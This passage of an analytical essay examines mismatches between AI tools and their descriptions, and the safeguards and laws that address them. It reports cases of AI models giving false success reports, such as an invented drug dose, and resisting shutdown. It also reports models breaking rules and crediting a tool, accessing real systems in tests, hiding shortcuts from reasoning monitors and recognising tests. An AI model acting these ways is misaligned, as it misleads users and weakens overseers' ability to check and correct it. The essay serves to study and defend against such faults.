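This is good evidence that scanners overstate malice, but the 0.52% figure is uncertain. The model saw only extracts, with at most 200 lines of documentation and 100 lines from each of three code files. Two reviewers checked 18 of the repositories by hand and judged all of them benign, but a sample that small is compatible with as many as 15% being hostile. A hostile author can also write documentation that fits the code. A match between a skill's behavior and its project's purpose makes malice less likely, but it also makes a mistake less likely, because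 the author probably intended the behavior.

Pandey and colleagues compared two methods on one set of skills. A model that read the files flagged 303 listings as threats, and an assessment of test runs flagged 44. Of the 336 listings flagged by at least one method, 11 were flagged by both. Unrelated methods would have agreed on about two, so the results are connected, but a marketplace would still accuse largely different authors depending on the method it chose. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because reading the files can reveal code that never runs in the test, and a test run can reveal behavior that isn't obvious from the files. Careful people also make mistakes. One of the team's reviewers reported that a skill was collecting a fingerprint of the user's device, but a second check showed that it was a random number generated on the user's machine.

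Scanners also miss malicious skills. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, scanned about 134,000 skills and had people review 359 that their detector flagged. The reviewers confirmed 131 as malicious. Of these, 82 were disguised as something harmless, and the existing scanners used for comparison missed most of those 82. Another 80 of the reviewed skills were offensive security tools. The detector was correct for 36% of the reviewed skills, or 59% if those tools count as correct detections. The paper reports a precision of 83%, which must exclude some of the 359.

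Many of these scanners are language models, and the wording of the question affects their verdicts. Shi and colleagues warn that a model asked to look for inconsistencies may "over-attribute suspicious intent". Asking the opposite question as well reduces the problem, but their checker only decides whether text and code agree. Deciding why they disagree is harder, and the files may not show the reason.

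### A model that reports work it did not do

Researchers have an advantage when the component is itself a model, because they can put it in the same situation hundreds of times and change one detail. But nobody agrees on what intent would mean for a model.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, studied what agents report when they cannot do a task. They wrote 200 tasks, such as answering a question from a file, and then broke the file-reading tool, supplied an irrelevant file, or asked for a document that did not exist. The instructions never encouraged dishonesty. The agent's final report is a description of its own behavior, and the researchers count a mismatch when

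$$\Phi(R_f, g) > \Phi(\tau, g)$$

Here $g$ is the user's goal, $R_f$ is the final report, $\tau$ is the full record of what the agent did, and $\Phi$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The inequality holds when the report describes a success but the record shows a failure.

All 11 models produced such reports. When the file-reading tool was broken, they failed to disclose the problem in 62.5% of tasks on average, from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. When asked to download a document that did not exist, they wrote a fake copy without labeling it as fake in 45% of tasks on average, though GPT-5 never did. These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the cases are still useful for testing definitions.

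In one of them, an agent could not find the dose of the blood thinner Xarelto but gave the user a specific number with a plausible explanation. Logs from such runs contain lines like "Dose found: None". Did the agent intend to mislead the user?

Ashton proposes definitions of intent that a court could apply to software. An agent directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

- It could have acted otherwise.
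- It is able to observe or infer the result.
- By its own estimate, the action could foreseeably cause the result.
- It aims at the result, or it had another option that, by its own estimate, was less likely to cause it.

The Xarelto agent could have reported that the dose was missing, which would have been less likely to mislead the user, so it meets the first condition and the second half of the fourth. The other two are harder to judge because they depend on whether the model represents the user's beliefs and predicts its effect on them. Ashton notes that some learning systems never explicitly predict the results of their actions. If the model did predict this effect, the false belief counts as directly intended, even if the model was aiming at something else. Ashton defends this generous fourth condition by arguing that courts, which cannot see inside a defendant's head, already infer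 aims from choices in a similar way.

Ashton also defines oblique intent, which covers side effects. An agent that takes action $a$ to bring about a result $Y$ obliquely intends another result $X$ if it is almost certain either that $a$ will cause $X$, or that $X$ will follow if $Y$ comes about. The second condition matters when the plan may fail. In the case of the aircraft bombed for insurance money, an unreliable bomb would make the passengers' deaths unlikely, with $P(X \mid a)$ well below 1. But the bomber still obliquely intends the deaths, because nobody survives if the plan works, so $P(X \mid Y) = 1$. Similarly, an agent that invents a dose to deliver an acceptable answer may obliquely intend the user's false belief, because the user can hardly accept the answer without believing the dose is correct.

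In 2023 Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues gave a causal definition of deception, in which an agent deceives someone by intentionally causing them to believe something false that the agent itself does not believe. The definition doesn't require a spoken lie, so planting a fake file can qualify. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explains that, under this definition, an agent believes a proposition if it acts differently depending on whether the proposition is true. The test for intention is also behavioral. Roughly, an agent intends a result if it would have had no reason to choose the action had the result been guaranteed anyway.

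We can't answer these questions from one transcript, but we can with experiments. If the agent behaves differently when the dose is in the file, for instance by copying it instead of inventing one, then the dose's absence affects what it does, which is some evidence of belief in the required sense. The test for intention is whether the user's false belief was part of the reason for the answer. In a relevant experiment, Guo and colleagues removed the fixed answer format, such as a choice from a list, that many of their tasks had required. The share of failures that went unreported then fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for one model, from 95% to 72.5% for another, and from 87.5% to 52.5% for a third.

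So a good part of the behavior seems to come from filling in the required format, with the user's false belief as a by-product. A by-product is not deception under the causal definition, but it can still be obliquely intended under Ashton's. The two approaches can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same run, even when nobody disputes the facts. Guo and colleagues say that such reports can arise without any objective to deceive, because training rewards answers that look complete and agents get only weak signals that a tool has failed.

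### Is it enough to look at effects?

Some researchers think that looking for intent attributes too much to models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It argues that the ape researchers read human traits into the animals, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing, and that AI research risks the same mistakes. The Xarelto transcript illustrates the risk. A person who wrote "Dose found: None" and then gave a patient a number would be lying, and it is easy to judge a model the same way without further evidence.

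One reply is that nobody needs to know about mental states. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, defines deception by its function. A system deceives if its signals lead a receiver to form false beliefs and act in ways that benefit the system, whatever, if anything, is going on inside it. Researchers can measure all of that from outside, and a patient who takes the wrong dose is harmed whether or not the mismatch was deliberate.

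*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) partly accepts this reply. It notes that deceptive behavior can do harm without any deceptive mechanism behind it, since "even old poker-playing computers harmed gamblers." A broad definition based on effects is therefore useful for classifying risks, but it is too coarse to explain why a model behaved as it did.

Suppose an author removes a feature from a tool and forgets to update the description, and the outdated claim keeps attracting calls. The description causes false beliefs and its author benefits, so a functional definition of deception, which considers only effects, could classify the case as deception. Such a definition may be enough for deciding whether users need protection, but it can't separate drift from deception because it excludes the cause of the mismatch by design.

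### Changing the instructions to find the cause

A clearer instruction can often help distinguish a deliberate mismatch from confusion. A confused model should improve, while a model pursuing a hidden goal should still have a reason to continue the behavior. Two recent disputes show how much this test can settle.

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, reported that some models interfered with a mechanism that was about to shut down their computer in the middle of a task. Many people took this as a sign of self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the cause was conflicting instructions to finish the task and to allow the shutdown. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority, the interference stopped. Models trying to preserve themselves would have had reason to resist the clearer order too, so the result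 is evidence against that explanation for the models they tested. But Palisade later reported that several models, including Grok 4, sometimes interfered despite explicit instructions not to.

The other dispute began with a currency converter from an official Google tutorial. Its instructions strictly prohibited the main model from doing arithmetic and told it to use a separate calculation tool, but the tool sometimes returned a completion message without a number. A researcher ran the converter with Gemini 3 Pro and looked at 20 runs in which this happened. In 16 of them, the model worked out the final amount itself and presented it to the user. None of those 16 answers disclosed that anything had gone wrong, and some credited the result to the tool. In some passages from summaries of its written reasoning, the model recognized the rule, considered reporting the failure, and then described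 breaking the rule to be helpful. The researcher concluded that the violation was deliberate and covert.

A critic thought that confusion was more likely. The model had instructions to stop if a tool returned an "error" status, but this message had none. The calculation tool was also supposed to write code for the calculation, so a tool that wrote code and returned no number had arguably done its job. The critic repeated the experiment on Gemini 3.1 Pro because the older model was no longer available. The model broke the rule every time with the original instructions, but never broke it after the critic rewrote them to require stopping and reporting any tool that seemed not to work.

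The researcher replied that the model could have been confused and still have known it was breaking a rule. It may have been unsure whether to stop, but the ban on arithmetic was plain. This reply has some force because the rival explanation here differs from the one in the shutdown case. There, it was a lasting goal, which should have persisted under a clearer instruction. Here, it is only a readiness to break a rule when the instructions are ambiguous, and a clearer instruction would remove the ambiguity. Both explanations therefore predict the critic's result, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

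Separating the calculation from the report helps here, as with MCP-PDF2MD. In the runs where the written reasoning acknowledged the ban, there is fair evidence that the model broke it knowingly, at least in the limited sense that it wrote about the ban before acting. Unclear instructions may also explain why it calculated at all, but not why it credited the number to a tool that had returned none. However, the researcher had not counted how often the incriminating passages appeared, and the critic pointed out that selected excerpts can support almost any theory.

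### How Anthropic reached a finding of recklessness

Developers have more evidence when their own models misbehave, because they have the full records. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organizations. The exercises asked the models to find a hidden piece of information on another machine. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

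At first, the explanation focused on human error. TechSpot reported that Anthropic called the incidents a "failure of operational security" but conceded that its models were not "perfectly aligned". If a model is told that its environment is simulated and sees no evidence otherwise, then breaking into a real company is an honest mistake, and whoever set up the test was careless.

In September Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which adds a fourth incident and puts more of the responsibility on the models. Its conclusion is based on transcripts of the runs, in which the models came across signs that their surroundings were real, discounted them, and continued with the task. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a secondhand account, describes this as biased reasoning. Anthropic called the conduct reckless and misaligned.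 It considered concealment separately and found no attempt at it in any of the four cases.

This approach is sensible because it replaces a vague question about intent with narrower ones that a transcript can help answer: what the model had been told, what it saw, how it responded, and whether it hid anything. But the finding matches the legal levels of fault only loosely. It fits if the model recognized the risk and carried on anyway. If the model instead talked itself into believing that everything was simulated, negligence might be the better word, because it should have recognized the risk and didn't. The written reasoning could look much the same in both cases.

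The absence of concealment is only partly reassuring, because a model operating on the assumption that nobody real is affected, and so nobody will object, has little reason to conceal its actions. Anthropic was also assessing its own product. It has since signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, for an investigation lasting at least eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents.

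### Why written reasoning and tests can mislead

Much of the evidence about models comes from the text they write before they act. If that text faithfully recorded how a model reaches a decision, it would be better evidence than any we have about a human author. Ashton similarly expects software to be easier to judge than people, because an investigator can open up a program. In an English murder case that Ashton quotes, the judge reminded the jurors that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" to see his intent.

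A language model's internals are hard to read, and its written reasoning can change without a matching change in its behavior. Google's October 2026 report *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* gives an example. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. According to Google, shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest, when part of the change was that a larger share of its shortcuts went unmentioned. This was concealment in the observable sense, though nobody had intended it. Google cites the case to explain why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

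A model's written reasoning may show no intent to deceive even when the mismatch was deliberate, because training may have removed the telling passages. Reasoning that states such an intent is stronger evidence, but a model can write a sentence that didn't cause its action. Examining the model's internal activity can sometimes help. Anthropic has described a run in which a tool returned 492 and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491. Internal analysis suggested that the model had used an answer it worked out beforehand and had not set out to deceive. But internal features associated with deception became active afterward, so even this evidence was mixed.

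A model may also respond to signs that it is being tested, which makes good behavior in a test poor evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Bad behavior is harder to interpret too, since a model that treats the situation as unreal may do things it would not do to real people. Both problems came up in the cases above. Some of Gemini 3's reasoning suggested that the currency task was a simulation, and in places used this as an excuse for breaking the rule. Anthropic's models had been told outright that they were in a simulation, and the question was whether they should have kept relying on that.

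Ordinary components can react to tests too, and their intent is often easier to infer. Liu and colleagues warn that sophisticated attackers may detect an isolated test environment and suppress the malicious behavior there. Code that checks for a security test and then hides what it does is strong evidence of its author's intent, because an oversight wouldn't produce it. A model, by contrast, can learn to react to tests during training without anyone intending it.

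## Do the right safeguards depend on the cause?

A law firm that wants its staff to use MCP-PDF2MD can protect itself the same way whether the author forgot to mention the upload in the description or left it out to collect other people's documents. It can run the tool in a sandbox that blocks all network traffic except to approved addresses. The first conversion will then fail, because MinerU does the converting, and the log will show a blocked connection to an outside server. The firm learns about the upload before any document has left its network, and it can decide whether sending contracts to MinerU is acceptable.

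### Safeguards that ignore the cause

Access limits restrict the files, addresses and commands that a component can use. Isolation separates the component from the rest of the machine so that damage doesn't spread. Confirmation requires a person to approve a consequential action, such as a payment or a deletion, before it happens. These safeguards limit the harm a component can do without anyone having to judge its author's intent. Shi and colleagues recommend all three to people who build AI applications. They add that an application should stop using a tool that departs from its description and switch to a safer one.

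Security engineers call this principle least privilege, meaning that a program should have only the access its job requires. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply it to skills, deliberately covering both malicious publishers and honest developers who write overly broad instructions. One example is a skill called deep-work, which records a user's working sessions and draws a graph of them. When the user asks for the graph, the skill also instructs the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect network settings and command history.

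SkillScope maps a skill's instructions and code and marks actions that don't seem to fit its declared purpose. It then generates user requests and replays the skill with each suspect action removed. It counts an action as excessive if the request didn't authorize it or if the task succeeds without it. It then rewrites the skill so that the action happens only when a request calls for it. Wu and colleagues found excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills. In their test, rewriting reduced the number of excessive actions by 89%, and every legitimate task still worked.

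A marketplace can also check for dangerous combinations of access without judging the developer's intent. Of the 6,309 skills that Pandey and colleagues scanned, 397 could both read credentials and contact the network, and 628 combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. In the second group, even a skill written in good faith could leak data if the model followed instructions hidden in the untrusted content. Pandey and colleagues note that both groups are small enough for people to review by hand.

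### Enforcing a list of capabilities

A description could itself limit a component if the software that runs the agent enforced it. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, sets out a design for this, which Metere's own company implements in its software. It works roughly like this:

1. Before the agent reads any outside input, the runtime (the program that runs the agent) reads the skill's manifest. The manifest lists the capabilities that the skill needs, such as reading files in one folder or contacting one named server.
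2. The runtime checks the signature on the skill, records the list and locks it for the session, so the agent cannot extend it.
3. When the model wants to do something, it sends a structured request. The runtime works out which capability the request needs and looks for it in the list.
4. If the capability isn't there, the runtime blocks the request or asks a person. The paper gives both answers in different places.
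5. If the runtime can undo the action, it holds the change in a buffer until the action succeeds. If it can't, as with sending an email, the action needs approval from a person or from a policy that the model cannot change.
6. The runtime logs the request, the decision and the result. After the session, it compares the log with what actually changed. Each change should match an approved action, and each approved action that the log records as done should match a change.

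The design has an important gap, because a runtime that inspects only the model's requests can't detect what a tool's own code does. With MCP-PDF2MD, the model asks only to run convert_pdf_file on a certain file, and the tool's code makes the upload. Scripts inside skills raise the same problem. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model receives a script's output but not its code. Closing the gap therefore requires restricting the script or tool itself, for instance with a sandbox.

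Another option is to inspect the code before it runs. In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026), Metere proposes a static analysis, which examines code without running it. For each script $p$, the analysis computes a set $\widehat{E}(p)$ that contains every effect the script could have, and possibly some that it couldn't. The skill passes only if

$$\widehat{E}(p) \subseteq D$$

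where $D$ is the set of declared capabilities. Shi and colleagues use the same kind of condition to define undisclosed effects, but here a violation keeps the skill from running. The price is that the analysis will sometimes reject harmless scripts.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, tested a similar method on 540 skills, half of them malicious. The method flagged none of the benign skills and, judging by the published scores, about 250 of the 270 malicious ones. Tracking how information flows through the code caught nothing that simple pattern matching had missed, which suggests the malicious skills in this collection were barely disguised. Even a perfect check of this kind would miss a skill that does harm using only the access it declared.

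Comparing the log with what changed also has limits. In 27,000 simulated runs, the comparison detected every fault that Metere introduced and raised no false alarms. But Metere introduced only the four kinds of fault that the comparison is designed to detect, so the perfect score mainly shows that the software works as intended. The comparison cannot detect an approved action that writes the wrong content to the right file, or data that leaves through a channel the log doesn't cover.

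### Why most declarations today grant permission

A skill's `allowed-tools` field, which Pandey and colleagues checked, lists tools approved in advance. Although it looks like a list of permitted capabilities, it restricts nothing in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where "every tool remains callable", according to Anthropic's documentation. To block a tool, the user has to add a deny rule to their own settings, so the restriction doesn't come from the author's description. Anthropic's developer documentation explains that deny rules apply even in a mode that otherwise skips permission checks.

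Mistral's *Skills*, part of the documentation for its coding agent, says more bluntly that the agent reads the `allowed-tools` field without enforcing it, and that the field "doesn't restrict anything". Both products follow the same open standard, which leaves enforcement to them. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the specification as calling the field "Experimental" and warning that support may vary. Li and colleagues report that Claude Code applies the field but that Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, ignores it. The same skill can therefore run with different permissions in two Anthropic products.

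MCP servers declare even less for a safeguard to enforce. Bhardwaj notes that a server declares the types of its inputs and outputs but not the access it needs, so a server that claims to search files could also run system commands.

Whether a list restricts or grants also determines which errors are dangerous. When a runtime enforces the list, leaving out a capability makes the skill fail, and an honest author soon notices. Listing too much gives the skill access it doesn't need. Under today's rules, leaving out a tool only means the agent keeps asking the user about it, so listing too much is the more dangerous error. Pandey and colleagues think this explains why developers of phone apps and browser extensions, which had enforced permissions, typically asked for too much, while skill authors more often list too little.

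Enforcement would therefore expose some drift by making the component fail, but it would also encourage authors to request more than they need. It would also require a richer vocabulary, because authors can't use the current field to declare that a skill reads credentials.

### What security scanners miss

If a firm cares about mismatches whatever their cause, scanning for attacks is a poor substitute for comparing code with its description. Shi and colleagues tested this on 197 real mismatches that their reviewers had confirmed. Their consistency checker found 192. Snyk's agent-security scanner, Agent Scan, found 50, and another such scanner, MCP-Shield, found 21.

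The 192 figure overstates the checker's performance because the researchers drew this sample from the checker's own verdicts. Its detection rate across the full collection is probably closer to 83%.

The researchers also created 280 artificial mismatches. The checker found 263 of them, Agent Scan 69 and MCP-Shield 8. This test favors the checker too, since the artificial cases follow the classification it is based on. But the gap is large, and the other two tools missed cases that would harm users whatever the author intended. Of 40 artificial tools that leaked data, Agent Scan flagged five and MCP-Shield one.

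These scanners are meant to detect attacks, so they aren't failing at that task. Consistency checkers miss a different problem, because they pass a malicious skill if its documentation openly describes what it does. A marketplace has good reason to use both.

### Faults that hide from checks

The best argument that cause matters rests on *adaptive faults*, which are faults whose appearance depends on whether someone is checking the component. Suppose a firm examines a random 5% of a component's calls, closely enough to recognize the fault whenever it shows. Let $c$ be the share of calls that the firm checks, and $s$ the probability that the fault shows on a checked call. If calls are independent, the probability of catching the fault within $n$ calls is

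$$P = 1 - (1 - cs)^n$$

If the fault shows on every call, then $s = 1$, and 60 calls give $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about a 95% chance of catching it. If it shows on one call in 20, then $cs = 0.0025$, and the firm needs about 1,200 calls for the same chance. If it never shows on checked calls, then $s = 0$, and $P$ stays at zero however many calls the firm makes.

| Fault shows on unchecked calls | Fault shows on checked calls | Calls needed for a 95% chance of catching it | Faulty calls by then |
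|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Always | About 60 | About 60 |
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | About 1,200 | About 60 |
| Always | 1 in 10 | About 600 | About 570 |
| Always | Never | No number is enough | No limit |

The rarer fault takes 20 times as many calls to catch, but the number of faulty calls by then is about the same. Every faulty call has the same 5% chance of being checked, so on average the firm catches the fault on the 20th faulty call. Random checking is therefore a decent safeguard against careless authors and many dishonest ones. For example, random checks will catch a provider that secretly sends a random share of requests to a cheaper model, if they can recognize the substitute.

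An adaptive fault invalidates this calculation because the checked calls no longer represent the others. In the third row of the table, the component recognizes nine out of ten checks, and the number of faulty calls rises almost tenfold. In the last row, it recognizes every check, so checking a larger share of calls would not help.

The firm then needs checks that the component cannot distinguish from ordinary use. For a fault that isn't adaptive, disguising the checks adds nothing, because the component behaves the same way in an obvious test. One way to disguise a check is to record every call and decide afterward which ones to examine, so the component cannot tell when it acts which calls the firm will examine. This works for the component's answers and logged network traffic, but not for anything the record leaves out.

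Adaptivity defeats only checks on behavior. A blocked connection stays blocked whether or not the component can detect a test, and code that stays inactive during a test is still in the file, where a reader or static analysis can find it. Adaptive faults are therefore most dangerous when the customer cannot read the code but must grant the component access anyway. This is true of a rented model and of MinerU, which needs the document to convert it.

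A component can also change after the check. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *SkillProbe* that a skill can pass an audit and "silently diverge at runtime". Wu and colleagues' SkillScope can ignore the author's intent, but it excludes behavior that appears in neither a skill's files nor their test runs.

### How many machines it takes to tolerate a fault

Reliability engineers have long had to decide how badly a failing part might behave. Suppose several machines keep copies of the same records and must agree on each change, so that the service survives if some of them fail. The standard result assumes that each machine has a list of the group's members, and that messages can be delayed for an unknown time but eventually start arriving within some time limit. Working machines must never accept conflicting decisions, and they must be able to continue despite $f$ failures. Then the group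 needs $2f + 1$ machines in total to tolerate $f$ that crash, and $3f + 1$ to tolerate $f$ that behave arbitrarily.

A group of $n$ machines, of which $f$ may never answer, has to be able to decide after hearing from $n - f$. Any two sets of $n - f$ machines have at least $n - 2f$ machines in common. If machines can only crash, one shared machine is enough to pass on an earlier decision, so $n - 2f \geq 1$ and the smallest group is $2f + 1$. If machines can also send false messages, up to $f$ of the shared machines might report different things to the two sets. To guarantee one reliable machine in the overlap, $n - 2f$ must be at least $f + 1$, so the smallest group is $3f + 1$. Tolerating one faulty machine therefore takes three machines if it can only crash and four if it can do anything. Fewer machines can be enough under other assumptions, such as a known limit on message delays combined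 with signed messages.

Engineers call arbitrary misbehavior a Byzantine fault. Avižienis and colleagues define a Byzantine failure as one in which users perceive the incorrect service differently, and some may even receive correct service. The definition does not mention malice. A damaged circuit that sends different readings to different machines fits it. A saboteur who only switches a machine off causes a crash. Tolerating Byzantine faults takes extra machines because the behavior is worse than a crash, whether or not anyone intends it.

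Many AI applications can avoid this requirement. If one trusted program sends a question to several models and counts their answers, $2f + 1$ models are enough to outvote $f$ wrong ones, even if the wrong answers are deliberate, provided the correct answers match. But voting doesn't keep the data private. A firm that sends the same contract to three conversion services has given copies to three companies.

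Voting also depends on the models failing separately. Avižienis and colleagues explain that identical copies protect against hardware faults if the parts fail independently, but not against a consistent design fault, because every copy has it. Engineers have to use separate designs to protect against that kind of fault. Copies of one AI model may likewise fail together, for example by being misled by the same description. If three models each make an error 10% of the time, independently, at least two will be wrong at once about 3% of the time. If they always make the same errors, that figure is 10%.

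A deceptive publisher can also undermine independence. Li and colleagues note that no skill marketplace ties publication to a verified identity, so one person could publish three tools under three names, and a buyer might count them as independent.

### Which safeguards suit which cause

Some safeguards help against every cause, while others make sense only on an assumption about the author.

| Safeguard | Mainly serves | Effect on drift | Effect on deception |
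|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits and isolation | Every cause | Limit the harm | Limit the harm |
| Confirmation of consequential actions | Every cause | Helps if the prompt shows the real action | Helps if the prompt shows the real action |
| Comparing code with description | Every cause | Finds outdated text | Finds lies that are visible in the code |
| Updating text along with code | Drift | Prevents it | None, since the author wants the text to be false |
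| Tests at release | Drift | Catch faults that show reliably | A component can pass and misbehave later |
| Verified identity | Deception | Makes the author easier to contact | Makes it harder to return under another name |
| Bans | Deception | Remove a component that an edit might fix | Stop a known deceiver from publishing |
| Checks that look like ordinary use | Adaptive faults | Usually no better than open checks | Needed if the component reacts to checks |

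Shi and colleagues advise developers to update a description whenever the code changes and to advertise only features that exist. This is good advice for developers who want their descriptions to be accurate. Guo, Chen and colleagues observe that earlier tools for keeping documentation and code consistent all depend on the author acting in good faith. A marketplace open to anyone has to account for bad faith too, because the description may be part of the attack.

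Verified identity protects against deception only indirectly. Metere stresses that a signature shows who endorsed a skill, not whether the skill behaves as described in its manifest. Verification helps mainly by making it hard for a banned publisher to return under a new name. Bans are incomplete, because removing a skill from a marketplace leaves the copies that people have already installed.

Li and colleagues describe a related weakness in which approving a skill also approves any changes its author makes later. Tying approval to one exact version would require the user to decide again after any update, whether careless or hostile.

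When the author knows that the description is wrong but has other priorities, a reminder to update it won't help. A marketplace would change those priorities if it refused new versions until the author disclosed important side effects, and no one would have to prove bad intent. Shi and colleagues recommend a similar rule.

### The cost of treating every component as hostile

Since users rarely know the cause of a mismatch, they could assume the worst about every component. How burdensome this is depends mostly on the safeguard. Metere argues that if every irreversible action needs approval, busy people will start approving everything as a formality. Metere doesn't measure this, but Pandey and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people become used to security warnings.

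Metere proposes asking a person for approval less often as evidence about a skill accumulates. An unverified skill needs approval for every irreversible action. Once a trusted signer vouches for the skill, whether or not it has also passed a demanding test, the runtime lets its declared actions go ahead without asking.

This saves attention for the cases that need it, but adaptive components are good at passing tests. A skill that recognized the test could behave perfectly, earn the higher rating, and then misbehave with fewer people watching. The runtime would still limit it to its declared capabilities, so the danger depends on how much harm those capabilities allow. After a successful test, it seems reasonable to stop requiring approval for writing to a scratch folder, but much less reasonable to stop requiring it for sending payments.

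Refusing doubtful components can also rule out most of the skills people use. Guo, Chen and colleagues ran SkillProbe on 2,500 skills from ClawHub, and over 90% of the most popular ones failed. SkillProbe's first stage blocks a skill if any one check flags it. Pandey and colleagues found signs of a threat in only about one skill in twenty, though in a different sample.

Access limits look less burdensome. In the SkillScope researchers' own test, narrowing what skills could do left every legitimate task working. The sandbox in the law firm example does break MCP-PDF2MD until someone approves MinerU's address, but that is one decision for one tool, and the limit then works without anyone's attention.

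### Intent or adaptivity?

Deliberate mismatches tend to be harder to catch, but the sampling calculation depends only on how often a fault shows during checks. Cases that involve only intent or only adaptivity help show whether intent itself makes a difference.

An author who invents a feature to attract calls is deceiving people, but because the feature is always missing, one ordinary test exposes the lie and disguising the test would add nothing.

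Adaptive faults can also be unintended. Avižienis and colleagues describe elusive faults, which appear only under conditions that are hard to reproduce, such as a system load above a certain level. A release test that sends one request at a time would never trigger a fault that depends on load, although the fault might appear constantly in ordinary use. In the calculation, $s = 0$, as it is for a component that deliberately hides. The remedy is similar too, since the firm has to check the component under real conditions. A model that has learned during training to recognize tests also belongs among these unintended faults.

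So adaptivity, rather than intent, determines which checks will work. But intent still helps predict what happens next. A fault that depends on load doesn't change when the firm introduces a better test, while a hostile author may study the test and modify the component to pass it. A firm that suspects deception should therefore expect its checks to become less effective over time, and rely more on access limits.

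A hostile author can also choose when a component misbehaves. Random checks limit the number of faulty calls, but not the damage each one does. If a payment tool works correctly until it handles one very large transfer, checking a random 5% of calls has a 5% chance of catching the theft. This is true even if the tool can't detect checks, so the problem is separate from adaptivity. An accidental fault could affect the same transfer, but it would have no particular tendency to occur there. Requiring confirmation of every large transfer protects against both.

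These precautions require what Avižienis and colleagues call a fault assumption, a design-time decision about which kinds of fault a system has to tolerate. They don't require a finding about a particular author. The decision can depend on the stakes. A law firm that converts confidential contracts should plan for a hostile component even if it believes the author is honest, while someone converting recipes can reasonably trust the description.

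## Where does existing law ask about intent?

A single false description can support several legal claims. Some require no proof of the state of mind behind it, some require proof of carelessness, and fraud requires proof of something close to lying. The remedies range from a partial refund to prison. Few courts have applied these rules to tools or skills that a model selects, so the most useful cases involve cars and AI products sold to people.

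### Promises and products

A seller who describes goods to a buyer can be liable if the goods don't match the description, even if the seller was honest. This is called breach of *express warranty* in American law, and nearly every state takes the rule from section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on sales. The buyer has to prove that the seller stated a fact about the goods, described them or made a promise about them, that this was part of the basis of the bargain, and that the goods didn't match what the seller said. The seller doesn't have to use the word "warranty" or intend to give one.

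Opinions and sales talk don't count. "The most effective function for this purpose", the claim that made models favor one of two identical tools, is probably sales talk. "Searches local and cloud files" is a statement of fact. If it is false, the usual damages are

$$\text{damages} = V_{\text{promised}} - V_{\text{delivered}}$$

where $V_{\text{promised}}$ is what the goods would have been worth had the description been true and $V_{\text{delivered}}$ is what they were actually worth. The buyer can often add further losses that the seller had reason to foresee, unless the contract excludes them. A general disclaimer does not easily cancel a specific description. The bigger obstacles for AI components are that the Code covers sales of goods, that courts disagree about whether software counts as goods, and that many tools and skills are free.

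Product liability also does not depend on the maker's state of mind, but it covers different harms. EU Directive 2024/2853 applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. Member states have until that date to write the directive into national law, and an injured person will sue under the national version.

The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the maker presented the product, so a false description can help make it defective. For example, a file tool presented as read-only leads people to expect that it won't delete anything. An accurate description doesn't always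 protect the maker from liability, though, because a warning alone cannot make an unsafe product safe.

Several provisions reduce the need to investigate what happened inside the company. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes a defect. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The maker generally remains responsible for defects that its own later updates introduce, which covers some cases of drift. It can escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but showing that it didn't know about the defect itself is not enough.

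Under the directive, only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property that the owner uses only for work and data used for professional purposes. A loss of privacy or money is not enough by itself. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds a free component into a commercial product can be liable if the component makes that product defective.

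### Advertising that misleads

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against a false description without proving that anyone meant to mislead. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". According to the FTC (2016), a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning that it would probably affect what the consumer does or decides. This definition of deception is broader than the one used so far because it includes honest mistakes.

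For example, Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text, claimed that the detector was over 98% accurate across all types of text. According to the FTC's summary of the case, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing, while Workado's users submitted marketing copy. In testing, the model correctly classified non-academic AI-generated text about 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

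The FTC did not have to find out whether Workado knew this. It alleged that the claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim. The second allegation would be enough even if the figure had turned out to be right. A company can therefore break the law by describing a component more confidently than its evidence allows, even if the component behaves as described.

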